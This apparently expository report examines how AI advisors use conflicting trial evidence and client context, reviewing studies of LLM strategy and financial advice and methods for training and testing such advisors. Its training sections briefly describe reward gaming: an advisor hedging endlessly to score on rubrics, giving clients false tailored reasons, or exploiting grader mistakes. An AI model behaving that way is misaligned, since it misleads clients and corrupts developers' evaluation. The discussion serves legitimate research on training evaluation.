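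This design makes it harder for the model to invent a result or lose track of its source. But Wang does not mention a prediction interval or any other measure of how much effects vary. For the five coaching trials, the procedure would give an average of 4 percent, and a user might have to open the individual records to find that one firm seems to have lost output. The planned improvements include better support for questions about external validity.

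Policy Atlas makes the type of evidence more visible. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* explains that the tool's developers first asked a language model to give each document a star rating, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell how the tool had reached them. In the current version, GPT-5.2 classifies each document from its title and abstract. The category sets the basic score, from one star for expert opinion to five for a systematic review, and fixed rules then adjust it, for example with a penalty for small samples. Users can also read the model's reason for choosing the category.

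The tool's weakness is that its score for a group of similar programmes may not reflect disagreement between studies. It takes the highest qualifying score in the group and caps it if, for example, there is only one study or the samples are small. Nesta does not list disagreement among the reasons for a cap. Five conflicting trials of coaching could therefore score as highly as five that agree, whereas a GRADE panel might lower its rating because of the conflict. A high score mainly reflects the kinds of study available, so it does not mean that a programme reliably works.

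The accuracy figure for Policy Atlas also measures only how often GPT-5.2 put documents in the same category as a person did, not whether the tool's summaries keep the limits of the studies. The two agreed on 69 of 90 documents, and with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 85 percent. Nesta acknowledges that developers of such tools have no agreed way to evaluate them, and has invited evaluation specialists to discuss common standards.

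## Does AI advice change when the setting changes?

An AI model can summarise five trials accurately and still give every client the same advice. Researchers check for this by describing different companies, countries or households to a model and comparing its answers. These tests show how models use facts about a client, but they generally do not include conflicting studies like the five coaching trials, so they do not show how models combine those facts with mixed evidence.

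### Strategic advice for companies

The test closest to the sixth firm's question concerns business strategy. Business researchers Romasanta, Thomas and Levina presented workplace dilemmas to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok (described in Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). Across 15,000 simulations, the models had to choose between two options, such as whether to pursue long-term or short-term growth, and whether to use technology to automate jobs or to support the people doing them.

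LLMs asked for strategic advice usually favoured the same option for different companies. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina) reports that the models chose the same fashionable strategies "almost uniformly", regardless of context. The researchers expected that a model that used the details of each case would choose different options for different companies.

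Changing the prompt made little difference. Models often kept the same preference when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons of each option. *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary from the University of Duisburg-Essen, reports that detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one. The summary advises managers to treat such mixed recommendations as a warning sign, but this is too strict as a general rule because a mixture can be the best choice, as when a firm coaches four-fifths of its managers and uses the rest as a comparison group.

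A forced choice may not be a fair test, because if supporting workers is better than replacing them at most companies, a good advisor should recommend it to most companies. To show that uniform advice is wrong, researchers need pairs of cases where they have good reason to think the better option differs. Varied answers would not be evidence of good advice either, since a model that chose at random would also give varied answers.

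A forced choice can also hide a change in the model's assessment. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent chance that supporting workers is right for one company and a 60 percent chance for another. It would choose the same option for both, although the second company has much more reason to run a pilot. The order of the options can also affect the choice. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that when models chose between options with uncertain rewards, small accidental differences between the options could grow into stable preferences. A test of strategic advice should therefore present each pair of options in both orders.

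A lack of context may partly explain the models' preferences, since a human consultant who knew only a few facts about a company would also have to rely on what usually works. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the preferences largely persisted when the models were given more detailed descriptions. The study is good evidence that models have strong default preferences about strategy, but weaker evidence that those preferences lead to bad advice.

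### The same portfolio question in 21 countries

*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a 2026 working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, tests advice to households instead of companies. Leading models received the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, each time in the country's own language. Their advice was nearly uniform across countries, even though their explanations referred to local circumstances. The choice of model affected the advice more than the country did.

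This unsupported tailoring is hard for clients to notice, because a household in one country sees an explanation that mentions its circumstances but doesn't see the nearly identical portfolio the model recommends to households in other countries.

The uniform advice is easier to criticise here than in the strategy study because this paper compares it with what academic finance would prescribe. The models instead followed ordinary consumer advice, and they didn't account for what the household owned and owed, even when the prompt stated it. A family with a large mortgage could therefore get much the same portfolio as one with no debts.

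Some models adapt their advice to the setting more than others. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how four models would divide a social budget in Spain and in Germany. The prompts described each country's challenges, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost identical budgets for both. Claude changed its budget the most. For Spain, where the prompt emphasised rapid ageing and underfunded long-term care, it gave 25.6 percent to pensions and 22.4 percent to health. For Germany, it gave more to health than to pensions.

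Claude's changes were consistent with the information in the prompts, but none of the models reproduced the structural differences between the two countries' welfare systems. If a model responds to whatever a prompt emphasises, its reliability is also limited by that of the person writing the prompt.

### Which facts change the advice

Two studies of personal finance looked more closely at which facts about a client affect the advice. Both concern households investing their own money, so their results may not carry over to organisations, whose decisions involve more people and different kinds of evidence.

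Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, created 1,000 artificial clients who differed in age, income, savings, risk tolerance and other features. These features varied almost independently, which made it possible to separate the influence of each one. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo fitted simpler statistical models that predicted the AI's portfolios from the clients' features, and measured how far the predictions depended on just a few features:

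FC = Σ s<sub>j</sub>²

Here s<sub>j</sub> is feature j's share of the total predictive weight. The feature concentration index, FC, is 1 if one feature has all the weight and 0.1 if ten features share it equally.

FC was 0.78 for the proportion that GPT-4o put into shares, about what one feature with 88 percent of the weight would produce. The simple model explained 88 percent of the variation in these recommendations. The dominant feature was the client's stated risk tolerance, which had 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight for most of the AI models, while income had very little. GPT-5.4, the largest of the newer models, spread the weight more evenly.

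Risk tolerance should matter a great deal in investment advice, but nobody knows exactly how much. The measured weights also depend on how widely each feature varied among the artificial clients. Ross and Lo accept that no single portfolio is correct, but point out that suitability standards also require an advisor to consider age, income, investment horizon and need for cash. Advice that depends almost entirely on one answer does not meet those standards.

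Ross and Lo also tested whether searching the web made the advice more personal. They measured the similarity between clients' portfolios with an index, J. The share of money that two clients would hold in the same products is 2J / (1 + J), and the table gives its approximate value for an average pair of clients. The table also shows how two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the explanations for 100 clients per model.

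| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio overlap without web search | 41% | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Portfolio overlap with web search | 41% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Explanation with search more relevant to the client | 17% | 87% | 45% | 37% |
| Explanation with search less relevant to the client | 62% | 3% | 6% | 3% |

With web search, the three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios, but the judges more often found that the explanations fitted the client better. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, but the pattern resembles the one across the 21 countries. An explanation that discusses a client's circumstances is therefore poor evidence that those circumstances affected the recommendation. Searching also made each portfolio more diversified, so the advice may have improved in other ways.

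In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. At each age, they took a prompt by a participant in a similar situation, replaced the participant's financial details with the simulated person's, and sent it to the model.

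Following the advice would bring most people closer to what is optimal under standard economic theory, with larger savings and more diversified investments. But GPT-5.2 often relied on simple rules, such as round numbers and fixed withdrawal rates in retirement. It also recommended cutting spending sharply after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid it. Results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

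The advice also varied with who wrote the prompt. Average wealth at age 60 was about 5 percent higher when the simulation used only men's prompts than when it used only women's. Gaps of similar size appeared between people with high and low financial literacy, and between those who had and had not used AI for financial guidance before.

Choukhmane and colleagues tested why men and women got different advice by randomly adding labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third came from the label, because GPT-5.2 recommended larger holdings when the same prompt was labelled as a man's. Race labels made essentially no difference.

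Advice can legitimately differ based on what people write, for example if someone writes that they want to avoid risk. The effect of the gender label is harder to defend. Women live longer on average, but that isn't a good reason for them to hold fewer shares.

A model can therefore adapt too little to facts that matter and also adapt to facts that don't:

| | Advice changed | Advice stayed much the same |
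|---|---|---|
| Fact that should matter | Prompts that mentioned economic uncertainty led to more saving | Models neglected what a household owned and owed |
| Fact that should not matter | "I am a man" led to a higher share of investments in equities | Labels for race had essentially no effect |

Making advice more varied would not correct both errors. A coaching advisor that ignored a rule against rearranging teams' work but reacted to staff turnover would give varied advice for the wrong reasons.

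### An AI business mentor in Kenya

The studies of strategy and personal finance measured what models recommend, not what happens to people who follow the advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues) measured the effect on real businesses in a 2023 randomised trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. About half got access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The rest received links to business guides, which they seem to have hardly used.

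The assistant's instructions were to learn about the business's location, type and needs, then offer three to five practical strategies suited to that business. The entrepreneur could ask for more detail about any of them.

Otis and colleagues did not detect an average effect of an AI assistant on businesses' revenues and profits. But businesses that had performed below the median before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant than similar businesses without it. Those above the median may have done over 15 percent better with it, although this gain was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

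The difference between the groups is more credible than the link between staff turnover and coaching, because Otis and colleagues registered the comparison in advance as one of only three and made it within a single trial. The p-value for the difference was 0.01, or 0.03 after correcting for testing three features. Caution is still warranted, partly because earlier experiments with AI assistance had mostly found the opposite pattern, with the weakest performers gaining the most.

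Stronger and weaker businesses got similar advice from the AI assistant. Both groups' questions averaged about 14 words, and the questions and answers covered similar topics. In a 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues report that a statistical model could not predict from the assistant's answers whether a business was strong or weak.

The assistant produced 4,207 different suggestions, and the most common label, "Community Engagement", appeared only 59 times. But many would suit almost any shop. Customer loyalty programmes, for example, appeared 104 times under five slightly different labels.

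Two conversations in the appendix show how much could vary in how well the advice fitted the business. A milk seller had raised prices because the supplier charged more, and was losing customers. The assistant's ideas included a free litre with every ten and occasional buy-one-get-one-free offers, which could have wiped out the profit the seller was trying to protect. When the owner of a fast-food business objected that a more distinctive menu would cost too much for customers on low and middle incomes, the assistant suggested cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. The milk seller's business had performed below the median and the fast-food business above it, but two conversations are too few to show that this difference in fit was typical.

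When the entrepreneurs described the changes they had made, 41 percent of those with weaker businesses and no assistant mentioned discounts or advertising. Having the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger businesses with the assistant more often credited it with helping them and described more specific changes. One found other sources of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the crucial difference was being able to tell more useful advice from less useful advice and knowing how to act on it.

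This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly because it did not randomise which suggestions entrepreneurs followed. In the control group, 55 percent of stronger businesses mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41 percent of weaker ones, so these measures are not bad for every business. They may have harmed weaker businesses in particular, or the losses may have had another cause.

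The trial also had no group that received a different kind of AI advice, so it cannot show that generic suggestions caused the losses or that better-tailored ones would have prevented them. It does show that access to the same assistant can help some businesses and harm others, even when the average effect is close to zero. The trial used GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models, and it is unclear whether a current model would have the same effects.

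The result also suggests a risk in leaving the choice to the client. The assistant listed several options and let the entrepreneurs choose, and those with weaker businesses may have chosen badly. An advisor that lists the five coaching results without a recommendation leaves the client with a similar choice.

### Possible reasons for uniform advice

According to Rogelberg, Romasanta and colleagues argue that models absorb the positive or negative associations of business terms from their training text, so "augmentation" seems progressive and "commoditization" outdated. The portfolio study fits this explanation, since consumer advice about investing is probably much more common online than academic work on it.

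But neither study tests this explanation, because both examined models that were already trained. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different text and compare their advice. An easier test would describe the same strategies without fashionable terms. If the preference disappeared, the words themselves probably caused it. If it remained, the model might have learned to prefer the strategy itself, or the strategy might be the better choice in most cases.

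Another possible cause is training that rewards the answers people prefer on average, which could favour advice with broad appeal over advice that suits an unusual client. Comparing finished commercial models cannot separate the effect of this training from the effect of the text the models first learned from.

Researchers have tested the third explanation, missing information about the client, more directly. In Kenya, the assistant often needed substantial detail to give useful advice, and a 14-word question rarely provides much. But both groups of entrepreneurs wrote questions of similar length, so short questions cannot easily explain why only the weaker businesses were worse off.

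Giving models more information helps only to a limited extent. Detailed company descriptions modestly reduced the bias in strategic advice. Models neglected household balance sheets even when the prompt included them. Ross and Lo gave every model a full client profile, but the models made little use of the relevant facts in it.

Choukhmane and colleagues got better results when they wrote a fuller prompt. It described the person's finances in detail, mentioned planning over a whole lifetime and asked the model to act in the user's best interest. GPT-5.2 then relied less on simple rules and recommended steadier spending, although it still did not rebalance investments as their values changed. Because the prompt added both facts and instructions, the comparison cannot show which of them improved the advice. A trial that added them separately could show whether a coaching client should focus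 on describing the firm more fully or on explaining how the advisor should use the description.

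## How could an AI advisor be trained to handle conflicting evidence well?

A fuller prompt improved GPT-5.2's financial advice, but few clients will write one, so developers would have to train the model to advise well without it. To do that, they need a description of the behaviour they want. OpenAI has published one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its model, Claude.

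### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

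Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is more explicit about uncertainty. It says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when this means disagreeing with official bodies. It counts deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty. Technically true statements can also breach honesty if they mislead through emphasis or implication.

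Neither company wrote these aims with conflicting trials in mind, but several apply directly to the sixth firm.

| Published aim | Company | Application to the coaching question |
|---|---|---|
| Match stated confidence to actual confidence | Anthropic | Mention the one-in-four chance that coaching won't pay for itself |
| Avoid deliberately vague answers | Anthropic | Make a recommendation as well as listing the five results |
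| Avoid misleading implications | Anthropic | Don't call coaching "especially suitable" because of a feature that played no part in the advice |
| Don't use context just because it is available | OpenAI | Leave staff turnover out unless it changes the estimate |
| Approach questions objectively by default | OpenAI | Give the same estimate to managers who like coaching and managers who don't |
| Help users reflect without deciding for them | OpenAI | Point out the rule against rearranging work, and let the firm choose |

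OpenAI's aim about context comes closest to a ban on unsupported tailoring. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The rule covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. A model should weigh the benefit of using such information against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. The turnover figure in a firm's personnel file could be current, correctly understood and suitable for the audience, yet have nothing to do with whether coaching works. OpenAI also wants models to separate what a user has told them from what they have inferred, and to answer questions about their use of context fully and correctly. A client who asks whether turnover affected the advisor's recommendation should therefore get a true answer.

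Clients may also bring their own theories. A manager who dislikes coaching might ask, "Since coaching fails in firms with high turnover, how should we tell head office?" OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update to the Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the October version, a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise be objective, and should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

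Neither document gives statistical guidance on how to weigh trials that disagree, how much a client's own data should count, or how strong the evidence for a moderator must be before it changes the advice. An advisor that wrongly believes turnover explains the losses at firms C and D could tell high-turnover clients to decline and accurately state its confidence without breaking a rule in either document.

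Some of the aims also conflict. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that it could make opinions more uniform. But Anthropic also wants direct answers and regards unhelpfulness as harmful. Recommending coaching to thousands of firms gives them a direct answer, but it also pushes them all toward the same view. OpenAI's Spec has a similar tension between serving what users would want on reflection and leaving the choice to them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage on this tension, in which OpenAI says a model may raise overlooked considerations but must not treat its guess about a user's eventual decision as the decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Mixed evidence is a hard case, and a few worked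 examples like the five coaching trials would probably help more than another general principle.

Publishing how a model should behave does not guarantee that it will behave that way. Anthropic describes its constitution for Claude as crucial to training but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may not always behave as it intends.

### How preference training can pool

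After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Developers then train the advisor to write answers with high scores.

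In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyse learning from raters' choices as if it were an experiment, with the answers as the treatment and the choice as the outcome. An answer can suit some people and not others. If the data don't record what makes raters differ, the reward model averages over their differences. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) call the missing information "hidden context" and show that the averaging amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

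Suppose raters compare three answers to the coaching question: adopt, pilot or decline. Sixty percent of the raters work at firms where managers can rearrange their teams' work, and they prefer adopting to piloting and piloting to declining. The other 40 percent work under a rule against rearranging, and they prefer piloting to declining and declining to adopting. The prompt doesn't mention a rule, and raters compare each pair of answers equally often.

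| Answer | Rank where managers are free (60%) | Rank where they are not (40%) | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Decline | 3 | 2 | 20% |

The reward model gives the pilot the highest score, about 0.3 above adopting. That gap implies that 58 percent of raters prefer a pilot to adopting, but only 40 percent do. An advisor trained on these scores would recommend a pilot to everyone. If "decline" had never been among the answers, adopting would have won by 60 to 40, and the advisor would recommend adopting to everyone instead. The advice therefore depends on which alternatives the raters saw and not on the client.

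Stating the rule in the prompt would let the reward model learn a separate ranking for each kind of firm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend essentially this, but the approach requires developers to know which facts to record and to show each kind of rater a full range of answers. With 15 possible features and few raters per combination, a reward model can fit noise, just as an analyst with only five trials can mistake noise for a pattern.

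Recording the context matters even more when raters write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about more specialised topics than other users and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model can't separate the effect of the topic on these preferences from the effect of the rater's expertise. Managers who ask about coaching may likewise be keener on it than most, and prefer answers that favour it. The reward model would then learn to score answers higher when they favour coaching.

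Features of the answers can also be correlated. If careful answers tend to mention the client's industry and size, the reward model may learn to reward those mentions instead of the care. Training could produce unsupported tailoring in this way, though nobody has shown that this explains the advice described in the studies of strategy and household finance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar favour deliberate interventions over collecting whatever data users generate. Here, raters could compare two answers that differ only in a sentence about turnover.

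Even perfect preference data would show only which of two answers a rater liked better, so if both overstate the evidence, training still rewards one of them. Raters also choose before anyone knows whether the advice worked. Three other training signals could tie the reward more closely to good advice, but each also gives the model ways to earn reward without advising well.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. Experts write one for each practice case, the advisor answers the case, and an expert or another AI model checks the answer against every criterion. The total becomes the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A rubric for the sixth firm might look like this:

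| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Reports that one of the five firms seems to have lost output | 2 |
| Gives a range for the client's own firm, not only for the average | 2 |
| Compares the estimate with break-even and recommends an action | 3 |
| Names the fact most likely to change the advice | 2 |
| Changes the advice because of a feature not shown to matter | −4 |
| Adds a caveat that could not affect the decision | −1 each |

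The easiest shortcut is endless hedging. An answer that reports the loss, gives the range, names a fact to check, adds four needless caveats and never recommends anything would get 2 of 9 points. Without the rubric's last row, it would get 6. People writing a rubric tend to think of things an answer should include, so they can easily end up rewarding length and caution.

A vaguer criterion, such as "takes the client's circumstances into account", would reward the advisor for adding local details to its wording. AI graders may be especially prone to this, since Ross and Lo's AI judges often rated explanations as more relevant even when the portfolios had become more alike. Graders can also be too harsh, as the AI judge in Singha Roy and colleagues' study seems to have been. Experts would need to regrade a sample of answers throughout training, because the advisor will adapt to the grader's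 mistakes.

Rubrics work best for the reporting part of advice, since anyone can check whether an answer mentions firm D's loss. They are less useful for prediction, because if the people who write a rubric wrongly believe that turnover matters, an advisor trained on it will learn the same mistake.

### Predictions for held-out settings

Real results can correct the experts. Developers take a programme with trials in several settings and hide the result from one of them. The advisor reads the other trials and a description of the held-out setting, then gives a probability, p, that the effect there exceeds break-even. Developers reveal the result and calculate the Brier score:

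Brier score = (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the effect exceeded break-even and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If the advisor gave a probability of 75 percent, it scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 when the effect exceeds break-even and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 when it doesn't.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

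q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

No answer can reduce the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. If the true probability is 75 percent, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.1875. Claiming certainty that coaching will help scores 0.25, and so does a noncommittal 50 percent, so overconfidence and hedging are penalized equally here.

The same rule can separate supported from unsupported tailoring. Suppose coaching is profitable at 75 percent of firms. A pooled advisor gives every firm a 75 percent chance of profiting from it, while a tailoring advisor gives 90 percent to the half with low turnover and 60 percent to the rest.

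| Expected Brier score | Turnover matters as the tailoring advisor thinks | Turnover is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled advisor | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Tailoring advisor | 0.165 | 0.21 |

Tailoring improves the score by 0.0225 if turnover matters and worsens it by the same amount if it doesn't. Preference training has no comparable penalty. But the difference is small compared with the random variation in any single result. Even if turnover mattered this much, it would take about 120 independent held-out settings for the tailoring advisor's lead to reach twice its standard error. Five coaching trials are far too few, so developers would have to train on many programmes at once and hope that the advisor learns in general how often an apparent moderator turns out to be real.

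A published trial may already be in the model's training text, so the advisor could recall the result instead of learning to predict it. Blocking access to published reviews, as Jung and colleagues did, doesn't remove what the model has already memorised. Changing the names of places and programmes may not help either if the numbers are distinctive. The safest trials to use are those that finished after the model's training data ended or that are still unpublished.

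Held-out results are also only estimates of true effects. The sixth firm has roughly a three-in-four chance of a true effect above 1 percent. If its trial were small, with a standard error of 6, the chance of an *estimate* above 1 percent would be only about two in three. Developers should tell the advisor how precise the hidden trial is and ask it to predict the estimate. They can't hold out settings that no one has studied, so an advisor could learn to predict results very well for enthusiastic early adopters, like the first utilities to send Opower's energy letters, but remain too optimistic about everyone else.

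### Simulated clients

Developers can avoid noisy and memorised results by training the advisor on simulated clients. A simulator first draws an average effect for an imaginary programme, then sets how much the effect varies between firms and which features, if any, change it. It then generates true effects for a few firms, adds chance errors to produce trial results, and describes a new client. The advisor reads the trial results and the description and recommends adopting or declining the programme. Because the client's true effect is known, developers can calculate the advisor's regret exactly. For a client that breaks even at 1 percent, adopting has a regret of 3 points if the true effect is −2 percent, and declining has a regret of 5 points if it is 6 percent.

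Bad luck can make good advice look wrong for one client, but luck averages out over thousands of clients. The program can also calculate the best possible advice, using partial pooling with the correct τ², as a benchmark. The same method could cover pilot studies if developers assigned each one a cost and let the advisor see the result before making its final recommendation.

The difficulty is choosing how the simulated world works. Suppose turnover seems to explain the poor results at firms C and D. If such patterns are real 80 percent of the time in the simulation, the expected effect at a high-turnover firm is about 0.4 percent, and the advisor learns to tell these clients to decline. If they are real 30 percent of the time, the expected effect is about 2.7 percent, and the advisor learns to tell them to adopt. The assumed share of real patterns therefore largely determines whether the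 advisor will pool or tailor. This share should come from programmes with trials in many settings, but few such programmes exist, and the share probably differs between fields.

If the simulator describes relevant features prominently and mentions irrelevant ones in passing, the advisor may also learn to respond to prominence instead of relevance. Real clients often emphasise the wrong things, so developers would need to mention some important facts only in passing, emphasise some irrelevant ones, and include many simulated clients for whom no local feature matters.

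Regret depends only on the recommendation, so it doesn't constrain how the advisor explains it. An advisor could correctly recommend coaching to every client and give each one a different false reason. Adding an AI "client" that rates how convincing the advice is would make this worse, because a reason that mentions the client's circumstances tends to sound convincing.

### Can language models predict effects?

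Developers could ask a language model to play the client's employees, once with coaching and once without, and treat the difference as the true effect instead of setting it themselves. An advisor might also use such simulations to predict effects for real clients. Both uses work only if language models can estimate effects.

Early results were encouraging. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. However, a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size, which matters to a client comparing an estimate with a break-even effect. Predictions that were all twice the true size would still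 have a correlation of 1.

Researchers usually check such simulations by comparing the simulated answers with real people's answers. Li and Ji (2026) object to this method in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. Suppose the real average is 50 without a programme and 53 with it. A simulation that gives 60 and 63 is 10 points too high both times but gets the effect exactly right. One that gives 51 and 50 is much closer to the real averages but predicts a loss of 1 point instead of a gain of 3.

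Li and Ji tested this using data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either saw one of 11 messages about climate change or were in a control group. Three small language models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two ordinary regressions, which had the advantage of being fitted to human answers.

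| Average error (percentage points) | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Effect of the messages | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models were nearly as good as the regressions at predicting answers, but their errors in estimating effects were twice as large. The two kinds of error were almost unrelated across countries, with a correlation of 0.10. Only three of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini's answers were most realistic were also among the ten where it estimated effects best. An advisor therefore could not assume that a predicted effect is reliable in a client's country because the model's predicted answers there are realistic.

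Making the models' answers more realistic could even make their predictions of effects less accurate. Li and Ji looked for better prompts using only the control group, as a developer without trial results would have to. Showing the models examples from similar people gave the most realistic answers but increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that led the models through a psychological theory of how values influence behaviour reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations, but a developer judging prompts only by realism would not consistently have chosen it.

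The models did worst on action, which is usually what an organisation wants to change. In the human data, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated data and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. The simulated people seem to act on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. A simulated manager who likes the coaching style might likewise use it every day, while many real managers would not.

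Li and Ji found the same general disconnect in two other experiments, in 12 and 27 countries. All three models were small and are now outdated, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current models. The warning about validation applies to any model, because predicting people's answers and predicting the difference between two sets of answers are separate tasks. A developer who builds simulated clients should take their effects from real trials or set them deliberately, and use a language model only to write the descriptions.

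Skill at forecasting events may not carry over to programme effects either. Forecasters predict whether something will happen, and eventually everyone can see whether it did. Nobody can see the effect of coaching directly, and a firm that coaches all its managers never learns what it was. Forecasters can also use recent news and the record of similar events, whereas the sixth firm's advisor has five trials and a description.

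### What developers have tried

Two of the three signals have worked in other areas. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on rubric scores for medical and scientific questions. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to the reward for correct answers, which made models' stated confidence more accurate without making their answers worse. Each question in the second study had a known answer, but an effect in a new setting is unknown until someone runs a trial.

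No published study appears to have used any of the three signals to train an advisor on conflicting trials, or to have compared an advisor trained to pool evidence with one trained to tailor its advice to the setting. The closest work changes how people use a finished model. Zyskind, for example, split the task into separate steps. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI is exploring new ways to teach the values in its Spec and has promised to share results. It has not said whether this work covers advice based on conflicting evidence.

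The signals would probably work best together, since regret can reward good decisions, held-out results can keep the simulated world realistic, and a rubric can check the wording. Adding up the scores would be risky, because an advisor could offset the penalty for inventing a local reason with a slightly better prediction. A developer could instead give no reward to an answer that misreports the trials or cites a feature the advisor did not use. To check whether the advisor used a feature, the developer would need paired cases that differ only in that feature.

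Simulated clients are easy to generate and rubrics need only experts' time, so the main shortage is of real results that no model has seen. Research organisations that run trials could let developers submit predictions before each new result comes out. A single moderator of the size in the turnover example requires 120 or more settings, so collecting enough results would take years for any one programme, but it could go much faster across all the programmes under study.

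## How can one test whether an advisor adapts for the right reasons?

An advisor that recommends coaching to one firm but not to another may be responding to a difference that matters or to an irrelevant detail, or its answers may vary from one conversation to the next. A paired-case test separates these explanations by asking the advisor about two clients who are identical except for one fact.

### The paired-case test

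A tester could give the advisor the five coaching trials and an invented sixth one, which also randomised whether managers could rearrange their teams' work. In the sixth trial, coaching raised output by 7 percent when managers could rearrange work and by 1 percent when they could not, and it helped teams with high and low staff turnover equally. The client needs a 3 percent gain to break even. If the tester changes the client's description from allowing managers to rearrange work to forbidding it, the advisor should switch from recommending coaching to advising against it. If the tester changes only the turnover figure, the advice should stay the same.

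The table shows invented results for three advisors. Each answered 100 pairs in which a relevant fact changed and 100 in which an irrelevant fact changed. The brackets give 95 percent intervals.

| Advisor | Recommendation changed with a relevant fact | Recommendation changed with an irrelevant fact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 (22–40) | 5 (2–11) | 25 |
| Y | 85 (77–91) | 60 (50–69) | 25 |
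| Z | 80 (71–87) | 10 (6–17) | 70 |

X and Y have the same difference but make opposite mistakes. X gives almost everyone the pooled recommendation and misses 70 of the 100 changes that matter. Y catches most of those changes but also alters its advice 60 times without good reason. Testers should therefore report both counts, not just the difference.

Whether X or Y does more harm depends on r, the share of the facts clients mention that should change the advice. If every wrong response costs the same, the rate of mistakes is

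r × (share of relevant changes missed) + (1 − r) × (share of irrelevant changes followed)

X makes fewer mistakes than Y when r is below one-half. Most details in a client's description probably should not change the advice, so X would usually be safer. X even makes fewer mistakes than Z if r is below one in eleven, because Z follows irrelevant facts twice as often.

Testers also need some pairs in which the two cases are identical. If X gave a different recommendation in 4 of 100 such pairs, its 5 changes after irrelevant edits could easily be due to chance. Testers also need to check the direction of each change. An advisor that switches from declining to adopting when a client introduces the rule against rearranging work has responded to a relevant fact, but in the wrong direction.

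Some relevant facts should change the estimate without moving it past break-even, so testers should record the advisor's estimate as well as its recommendation.

### What paired tests have found

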